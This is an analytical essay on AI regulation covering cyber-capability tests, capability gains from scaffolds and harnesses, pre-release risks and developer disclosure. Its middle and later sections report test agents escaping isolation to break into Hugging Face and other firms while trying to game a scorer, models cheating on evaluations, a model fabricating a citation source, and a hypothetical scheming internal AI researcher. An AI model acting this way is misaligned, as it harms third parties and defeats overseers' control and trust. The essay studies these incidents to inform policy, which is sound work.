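AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that runs from initial reconnaissance to control of a whole company network. AISI estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The next month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*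 reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. However, the network was weakly protected, with no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The range's network was much better protected, and its builders had not deliberately included a route through it. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the range in all 12 attempts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 completed runs and that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it.

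Given only a goal, the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost 168 dollars. Better software around the model or a larger budget could improve performance.

There are good reasons not to treat this as a forecast of real attacks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to intrusions. The network was small, lacked some recent security updates and had no cloud services, which most organisations now use. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. An official of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's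 Offensive Capabilities*, said that the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Other tests use real software. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI tested it on 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra turned flaws into working attacks much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, also reports that the model discovered new flaws in widely used software. But Astra failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and solved none in the most difficult category.

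Capability tests can mislead because, as AISI points out, a model may seem to have completed a difficult task when it has cheated by exploiting a weakness in the test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs in cyber evaluations, and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating could inflate some scores, but it could hardly explain the new flaws that Astra found in real software.

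These results fit the claim about context much better than the phishing email does, because the model supplies most of what makes the attack dangerous. The target's defences still matter a great deal, but a regulator would learn nothing about them from a rule on how a hospital or an employer may use AI, since the victim may have no connection with the developer, the deployer or the user.

### Defenders need the same capability

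A model that can find software flaws for an attacker can also find them for the company that needs to fix them. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the cybersecurity community has generally concluded that the world is better off if everyone has offensive capabilities than if only attackers do. If that is right, a developer that withheld such a capability from everybody could make things worse.

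Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating an attack on its own systems. Axios reports that the guardrails of American frontier models hindered the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An attacker could have downloaded the same model.

O'Keefe argued in another post of May 2024 that widespread access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence. Slow patching is one way this could happen. Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program that runs on a million computers, and the program's maker publishes a fix the same day. If 95% of owners install the fix within a week, 50,000 computers are still vulnerable, and attackers with the same model can target them. The owners of those computers have not benefited, although defenders may have gained overall.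 After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to take old systems offline if they could not monitor or update them, which is demanding for a hospital with old equipment.

It therefore matters who gets a capability first. A developer can give software makers and security teams early access, and can verify their identity in ways that are harder to fake than the wording of a request. This gives up open access to keep more of the usefulness and the safety. It also makes context matter again, because the developer needs to know who the user is. The claim that a capability is dangerous in anyone's hands is therefore a reason to restrict open access to it, but it doesn't settle who should have access.

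### Which capabilities fit the claim

The ability to produce sexual images of children fits best, because a developer that blocks it sacrifices no legitimate use.

The harm from persuasive writing depends on context. A model that refused to write anything false could still be useful to a propagandist, who could ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Homework help also depends on context, since the model can't distinguish a question from an assignment from one asked out of curiosity.

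Autonomous cyberattack now fits the category of dangerous capabilities that do not depend on context reasonably well. The 2024 estimate of low marginal risk concerned the open models of that time and cannot be used to judge Astra. It is still uncertain how these models would perform against networks with people defending them, and how far the benefits to defenders offset the danger. The evidence is strong enough to justify requiring developers to test for the capability and control access to it, but not requiring them to withhold it from everyone.

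Help with biological weapons is the hardest to classify. The potential harm is the greatest of these examples, but the model mainly supplies knowledge, and the user still needs materials, equipment and manual skill. The trial of novices found that models from mid-2025 gave at most a modest benefit. Newer models may help more, and the same models may give more help to trained biologists, whom the trial did not study. A law requiring developers to measure this capability in each new model would be easier to defend than one assuming that every frontier model has it.

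## How much of a system's ability comes from the model

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities is useful only if the tested model resembles what people will later use. The capability argument includes this assumption, since one of its premises is that the model supplies most of a dangerous capability. But people rarely use a model by itself. They use a system, which combines the model with software, tools and computing time, and the developer may have supplied none of these additions. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that the additions account for a growing share of progress. If they mattered more than the model, a duty on the developer would fall on the wrong company.

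### Four ways to improve a trained model

Scaffolding is software that calls a model repeatedly and organises its work. A scaffold might prompt the model for a plan, carry out the first step, such as a web search or a computer command, then feed back the result and prompt the model for the next step. It also manages memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, for example, gives a language model a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Whoever builds the product controls the scaffold, whether that is the developer, a deployer or an attacker with an account.

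More computation at run time lets a model reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. The chance that 20 independent attempts include at least one success is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64.

Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise the successful one, which is easier for a cyberattack than for a laboratory protocol. The model must also have some ability to begin with. If it succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, 20 attempts would raise the chance of success to only about one in 5,000. The user decides how much computation to buy, and the company running the model can set a limit.

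Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller dataset. It can add a skill or remove refusals. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers decides what fine-tuning to allow, but its control is imperfect. The paper cites one experiment in which researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through an API to act on harmful instructions, and another in which fine-tuning on harmless datasets accidentally weakened models' safety training. If the weights are open, the developer cannot control how others fine-tune the model.

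People can also combine models. One model can plan while others do the work, or one can grade another's answers. The person who assembles the combination controls it, and the developers of the parts may never have tested them together. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for CERRE, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital in which one AI system scores patients' surgical risk and another uses those scores to set alarm thresholds on the ward. If the first vendor recalibrates its system to make it more accurate, the alarms may become less reliable, even though nobody has changed the second system.

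These improvements can be large. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Davidson and others estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same benefit as each technique. Most of the techniques were worth more than a fivefold increase, and many more than a twentyfold one. With a twentyfold gain, a model trained with 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, which is above the American threshold. But the study measured each gain on particular benchmarks with the models of the time, so the same technique might do much less for a current model or a different task.

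### Non-model gains

Goemans and colleagues call improvements that do not come from the base model "non-model gains", and divide them into three kinds. Inference gain comes from using more computation at run time. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools and narrow fine-tuning. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer did not have, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's list of undisclosed software flaws.

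The paper reports no experiments of its own. In one of its examples, Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini when it used more computation per answer. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Outsiders cannot test a model with a government's secrets, so for asset gain the paper can only cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

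These comparisons suggest that an attacker who can't jailbreak a closed model may get some of the same help by running an open-weight model with more computation. They cover only selected benchmarks, so they don't show that a small model matches a large one in general.

For developers, the difficulty is elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. A developer cannot try every scaffold before release, and once someone publishes a good one, anyone can copy it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers ask what a person could get out of the model with given resources and time, instead of looking for an absolute limit. They also want developers to watch public leaderboards and code repositories after release, and to retest the model when somebody finds a better technique.

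Goemans and colleagues would ask little of most companies that build on a model, since a language-learning app or a customer-service agent does not advance the frontier. But a company whose coding assistant or agent is significantly more capable than the underlying model could run its own dangerous-capability tests and add safeguards, especially if the product is for coding, cybersecurity or AI research. The model's developer would help by explaining what its own tests covered. They admit that these companies are hard to identify. Identifying them is also somewhat circular, because a company may need to run the tests to learn whether it should run them.

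Nine of the 11 authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if regulators spread its burden across more companies. However, they argue for supplementing the duties on developers, not replacing them.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human testers. In September 2026, on the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with another.

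The harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's researchers changed both settings and ran the public games again. The table shows their results beside ARC Prize's results for Astra on a semi-private set of games.

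| Model and reasoning setting | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum (semi-private games) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none (semi-private games) | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On this test, better memory raised Astra's score more than extra reasoning did. Astra scored 99.9% at a lower reasoning setting than when it scored 62.7%, and the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning.

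A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and a regulator who saw only the 62.7% would have badly underestimated what Astra could do. But the gap does not show that a clever outsider can add 37 points to a finished model, because OpenAI designed these memory features, trains its models to work with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. The Standard harness lacks these features, which OpenAI's ordinary customers get, but ARC Prize has a good reason to use it, since it allows different companies' models to be compared on equal terms. The size of the gap also may not carry over to cyberattacks, because the games have fixed rules and no opponents trying to detect an intruder.

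Comparing scores from different harnesses can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. TNW found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. When both models used that harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the gap came from changing Astra's harness.

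### How far the model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues discuss an objection to their argument, that the base model still limits what a scaffold can achieve. Many of the best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. The ARC-AGI-3 results also fit this objection. With similar memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38% and Astra reached nearly 100%, though on different sets of games.

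Some models can also build part of their own scaffolding. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize rightly treats the results as the combined performance of model and tools, but Astra made these tools itself. As models get better at making their own tools, the developer's test may become a better guide to what a system can do, provided it lets the model write code.

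Outsiders also find improvements. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition, calls the "refinement loop" that year's main theme. In a refinement loop, a program repeatedly revises its solution to a task in response to feedback. Some people built these loops on top of commercial models. Attackers can do similar work. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Anthropic's Claude Code in autumn 2025.

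One argument against a regime that covers only frontier developers is that the minimum level of widely available ability is rising. Even if the most capable systems always need a frontier model, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level with a cheaper model and a good scaffold. This is a serious problem for such a regime, but not a reason to leave frontier developers out, because the most dangerous systems still depend on their models.

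The case for developer duties therefore still holds despite non-model gains, but it is incomplete. The model sets a range for what the finished system can do, rather than fixing it as the case assumes. The developer can explore much of that range by testing with good scaffolds, fine-tuning and a large computing budget. A single test before release with a minimal harness would not be enough. The developer should also leave a margin for techniques nobody has found yet, and Williams and colleagues note that many developers already include such buffers in their capability assessments. No margin can reliably cover asset gain, so a laboratory that adds secret pathogen data to a model would need a duty of its own.

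### Duties for those who modify models

Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with companies and individuals who modify someone else's model by fine-tuning or scaffolding it. A government could regulate these modifiers directly, which would let it act against someone who strips out safeguards. But there are many modifiers to regulate. The Hugging Face platform reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from about 1,000 to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would also cost small firms proportionally more, and a firm that reaches a model only through an API may be unable to see what risks its changes create.

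Alternatively, the original developer could be responsible for modifications it can foresee. It could vet customers who want to fine-tune, restrict dangerous changes and warn customers which changes are unsafe. This keeps the number of regulated companies small, but it encourages developers to forbid useful modifications or closely monitor their customers. Many of these measures are also impractical for open-weight models. If the law restricted only the developer's own training, the developer could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

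The third option is to rely on voluntary guidance and existing law. Guidance is quick to issue and lets a government test requirements before making them binding, but many small modifiers may ignore it. Under tort law, an injured person may struggle to prove that a particular modification caused the harm.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and requiring regulated developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. They would wait for more evidence before regulating modifiers, since they found verifiable cases of harm "surprisingly scarce". If that evidence emerged, their rules would cover anyone who modifies a regulated model and either knowingly makes a significant change to its safeguards or has other reasons to think the result could be unacceptably risky. That person would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable or that new safeguards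 had dealt with it. This is a sensible rule for companies, but criminals would not register, so for them it would mainly provide a ground for punishment.

The EU's approach is more mechanical. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The example model from the first section took 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold would be 9 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute would fall short by a factor of 33, and writing a scaffold uses no training compute at all. The indicator therefore misses the low-compute improvements that Davidson and others measured.

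The Commission expects few modifiers to exceed the threshold at present. A modifier that exceeds it when changing a systemic-risk model takes on the full duties for such models, because the Commission thinks the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen so large a change. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the guidelines do not specify whether successive modifications are added together, so it is unclear whether four rounds of fine-tuning at 10% each would exceed it.

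The AI Act has a separate rule for companies that give a system a high-risk purpose, such as recruitment, but Schnurr finds it badly suited to agents. A company might add planning and tools to an office assistant without intending it for recruitment, and the assistant might then start ranking job applicants on its own. Neither the compute indicator nor the rule about purpose would then clearly place a duty on that company.

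## Risks that arise before a model is released

Deployers and modifiers can share responsibility for a model only once they have access to it. By then the developer has trained and tested the model, and its staff may have used it for months. The pre-release argument is that a model can already cause severe harm during that period, and that the duty to prevent it has to fall on the developer because outside deployers and customers do not yet have the model.

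An opponent could answer that a developer running its own model is also a user, so a legislature could write a rule covering the use of models for AI research or security testing. Such a rule would bind almost exactly the same companies as a duty attached to the model itself, so the two approaches differ mostly in name. A better objection is that other laws already bind developers, or that developers already take enough care voluntarily.

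The argument covers three risks: theft of the model's weights, harmful acts by the model during testing, and misuse or loss of control when the developer's own staff use it. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can use the model as freely as if it were open-weight, and copies can spread quickly, as the LLaMA leak showed. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, names foreign states, terrorist groups and competitors as possible thieves, although theft is outside its main analysis.

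A developer has a reason to prevent theft, since it would lose its lead over competitors. But it may spend too little on security, because much of the harm would fall on other people. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion, and that better security would cost $20 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 3% to 2%. The developer would not pay for the security, because it would save an expected $10 million a year. Society as a whole would save an expected $110 million a year. These figures are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever outsiders bear most of the loss.

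A law against theft may not deter a foreign intelligence service, so the developer and any cloud company that hosts the model's weights must protect them. The risk of theft continues after release if the weights stay private, and ends if the developer publishes them. A security duty would therefore make more sense if it applied for as long as the developer kept the weights private, whether or not the model had been released.

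### Break-ins during tests

A cybersecurity test with the model's safeguards switched off is safe only if the model cannot reach real computers. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their models had broken into real computers.

The attack that Hugging Face was investigating in July came from one of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, when agents were still in training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in early July did not know its full significance. They closed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests, but agents were on the internet again on 8 July.

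On 11 July the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Over the next few days they ran code on dozens of them and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They then turned to OpenAI's network, and had full administrator access to a research cluster by 19 July. OpenAI began investigating that day after a security alert, and the next day it connected the activity to the earlier break-in, which Hugging Face had already made public.

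In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators, from the model-testing organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises that account as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments.

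The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

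The attack did modest damage for its size. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the test. OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents used four accounts on other online services. Its August report describes no effect on OpenAI customers' data.

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the activity, so a legal duty that began at release would never have applied to that model. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to a shorter post with the same title by Greenblatt (2026).

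OpenAI also already had precautions that might have stopped the attack, but it did not use them in these tests. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both estimates itself, when it already knew what to look for. Some safeguards would also defeat the purpose of a test, because a test reveals little about the skill of a model that refuses to attack anything. But monitoring does not stop a model from showing its skill, and only OpenAI could have switched it on.

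OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a developer that inspected a few hundred runs by hand would probably have found nothing.

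In the most serious case, Claude gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's production data. In another, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The behavior of an unreleased research model supports this view, because it stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real. The behavior of Claude Opus 4.7 fits less well, since it carried on in all four of its runs.

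The same fault at Irregular affected three other developers:

- OpenAI disclosed on 4 August that its models had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, according to Hamit (2026), in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*. This was separate from the Hugging Face attack.
- Meta confirmed on 5 August that a model had broken into another company's systems. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, cites a report that the model also made changes there.
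- Google confirmed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. The model stopped each time, according to the Google executive quoted in NDTV Profit's *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*.

"Pre-release" is only a rough name for this risk, because developers keep testing models after release, and a badly isolated test is dangerous at either stage. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, identify Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had recently released. A duty to contain tests should therefore apply whether or not the model has been released.

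None of these incidents caused the severe harm that the argument describes, which would require a further step, such as an agent disabling a service that people depend on. But they show that four leading companies failed to keep their models away from real systems, and that the models could use that access. OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It would be reasonable to require better containment on this evidence rather than wait for a severe case.

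### Internal deployment

Stix and colleagues expect developers to deploy their most advanced systems internally first and give several reasons why this could be riskier than selling the same systems to customers.

Internal systems may have weaker safeguards than released ones. Safeguards often make a model less capable, and developers already experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have access that no customer would get, such as to the company's computing clusters, its research code or even the system's own weights. Developers have less incentive to make an internal system reliable, because their reputation with customers does not depend on it.

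The most valuable internal use may be AI research itself. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) notes that OpenAI aims to build "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Stix and colleagues worry about what would happen if such a system were scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In their scenario, the company gives the system access to the code and computing power used to train its successor. The system produces code faster than people can review it, so staff approve more of it without a close look. It then uses this freedom to gather resources or to pass its goals on to the successor, and no customer is in a position to notice.

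Stix and colleagues note that a rogue employee could cause similar damage by misusing an internal system directly, or by tampering with the training of the next model so that it secretly serves him. They also worry that a company far ahead of its competitors could gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside the company realised.

They acknowledge that much of this is speculative, because little is public about how companies use their own models. Some newer evidence is mildly reassuring, since it shows that OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents before the July incident. But agents in a test still gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This makes one step of the scenario, a model gaining control of its developer's computers, much easier to believe, although the test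 was not strictly internal deployment and the agents were not secretly pursuing a long-term goal.

The amount of internal use matters too. Stix and colleagues argue that competition could lead companies to keep their best models to themselves, both to speed up their own research and to stop rivals from learning from the models. Their evidence is thin. For example, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before release, but a company may delay a release just to do more testing. If Stix and colleagues are right, a law that applied only to released models would cover a smaller share of the most capable models over time.

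### Whether developers already have enough reason to take care

In the United States, breaking into someone else's computers already carries criminal and civil liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026), a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a crime. Schneier, a security expert, asked why nobody was bringing charges against OpenAI. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988, which he also describes as an experiment that escaped the lab.

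The difficulty is that the American computer-crime statute requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) treat whether a company is liable for an autonomous agent's acts as an open question. British law may have a similar gap, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 did not anticipate the negligent or reckless release of a system that could cause real cyber harm. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* asks whether such a release should be an offence.

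A negligence claim would suit these cases better because it would not require intent. Hugging Face could argue that a careful developer would have monitored its tests. But victims have to know about the harm before they can sue, and the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not detected the intrusions themselves. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, so it is of little use once a model has been stolen or its developer has lost control of it.

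This objection defeats a careless version of the argument, which claims that no law binds developers before release. General criminal and tort law apply to them as to everyone else. But those laws mostly do not specifically require developers to take precautions beforehand, or make anyone responsible for checking that they do. The pre-release argument is therefore a reason to supplement general law, and it shows that rules on how models are used are not enough on their own.

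Another objection is that Irregular, a contractor, was responsible for several of the failures. Meta blamed the break-in on "a misconfiguration by Irregular", and a single fault in Irregular's test environment affected four developers. Irregular could have prevented all of those incidents by fixing the fault once, while each developer would have had to check for it separately. If duties should fall on whoever can most easily prevent harm, this seems to support placing one on companies that run tests.

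The developers could still have helped. They decided which models to send and which safeguards to switch off, and they could have required Irregular to prove that its environment was isolated before testing began. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have checked the internet connections and read the logs more carefully, and says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A legal duty on developers would give all of them a reason to require such checks in their contracts. The objection does not apply to the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own infrastructure.

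A duty that is too strict could discourage developers from testing their models. A company that faced heavy penalties whenever a test went wrong might run fewer difficult tests or stop hiring outside testers, and it would then know less about its models' dangerous capabilities. Requiring developers to isolate tests, monitor them and report failures would be safer than penalizing them simply because a test failed.

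The third objection is that companies responded without being forced to. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found signs of a problem. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, adds that the incidents led to a temporary halt in training. OpenAI locked away the research model's weights, paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. A government agency could hardly have reacted as quickly as Anthropic did.

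But these pauses began after the break-ins. OpenAI had seen warning signs in late May and restarted its tests in July after fixing only part of the problem. Companies also decide for themselves when a pause ends. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It may have had good reasons, but it did not need outside approval.

A company can also withdraw a promise to pause. Anthropic had pledged to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. A voluntary policy is therefore a weak substitute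 for law, which can bind competitors at the same time, at least within its territory.

### Which laws cover internal use

Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules treated internal deployment as of January 2026. The EU entry includes the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which details how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | Main gaps |
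|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Apparently, once a company puts a system into service for its own use or builds the model into a system | Exempts systems made and used solely for scientific research; requires detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with quarterly summaries of the risks | Leaves key terms such as "extensively" undefined; has no independent check on what companies report |
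| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with quarterly summaries | Has the same undefined terms and no independent check; applies only within New York |
| Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | No enforcement until the developer releases the system externally | Leaves out systems that stay inside the company, however dangerous |

New York has since amended its act to bring it closer to California's, and the comparison predates the Illinois law. The federal bill directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, but it would not cover systems used only internally, where Kwon and Casper think those risks are most likely to appear.

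OpenAI's research model illustrates these gaps. A model that never goes on the market would not need the EU's detailed report, so the main document about it would be the company's general safety framework, though the EU's duty to report serious incidents applies throughout a model's life. The federal bill would provide no means of enforcement. The state laws are harder to apply, because they refer to internal use and OpenAI was testing the model. A lawyer could argue that the experiment was research and not use, even though OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in it. Legislators could avoid this argument by naming training and testing in the law.

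Timing is also a problem. Kwon and Casper note that companies can change internal systems continuously, rather than in the separate versions that customers would see. Neither state law defines which changes require a new disclosure between quarterly summaries, and the EU code lets the developer decide which changes are material. In OpenAI's case, 46 days passed between the first unintended internet access and the break-in at Hugging Face, about half a quarter. A regulator that relied on quarterly summaries could have first heard of the problem after the attack.

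Laws that apply to "deployed" models may cover some models before release. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 laws and proposals in the United States and the EU and found that most used "deploy" in a way that could include internal use. Whether it does depends on how a court or regulator reads the word, and a developer with an unreleased model has good reason to prefer the narrower reading.

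A law that clearly covers internal use may still achieve little if it only requires disclosure. When a developer discloses a flaw in a released model, deployers can add a filter or switch to another model. Before release there are no outside deployers to do this, so disclosure helps only if a regulator can act on it or publicity embarrasses the company into acting. Pre-release risks are therefore a better argument for requiring precautions, such as securing weights and monitoring tests, than for requiring disclosure alone.

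Such duties have precedents in other industries. American nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit their trial plans to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing, as Kwon and Casper point out. Inspectors at an AI company would need considerable expertise and would see valuable secrets, so this would be expensive. A cheaper start would be to use SB 53, which binds large developers to the safety frameworks they publish. After July, OpenAI told its staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was false. California could enforce that rule if OpenAI put it in its published framework, although OpenAI could later revise the framework.

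## Information that only developers hold

Anthropic searched its own test records and found that Claude had broken into real systems. Hardly anyone else could have made that search. Supporters of the information argument conclude from cases like this that the law should make developers disclose what others need to know about their models.

### What outsiders cannot see

The table lists what the argument mainly concerns. A near miss is an incident that could have caused serious harm but did not.

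| Information | Why a regulator would need it | Why a deployer would need it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | To learn what capabilities are coming and what a company already runs internally | To prepare for what attackers may soon have |
| Internal test results | To judge whether a release is safe enough | To decide which tasks to trust the model with |
| Training methods | To know how far to believe the test results | To predict where the model will fail |
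| Near misses | To spot a fault that several companies share | To limit an agent's permissions in time |
| Safeguard failures | To check claims that a model refuses dangerous requests | To add filters of its own |
| Patterns of misuse | To warn likely victims and the police | To recognise the same misuse among its customers |

How a model was trained affects how to interpret all its test results. A model that saw the questions during training can score well without having the skill being tested, and only someone with the training data can check for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 developers and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

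Near misses can stay hidden for a long time. The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, when OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model couldn't find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a hosting service and later tried to cite that file as its source. OpenAI told the public eleven months later. Anyone who found the file before then would probably not have guessed where it came from.

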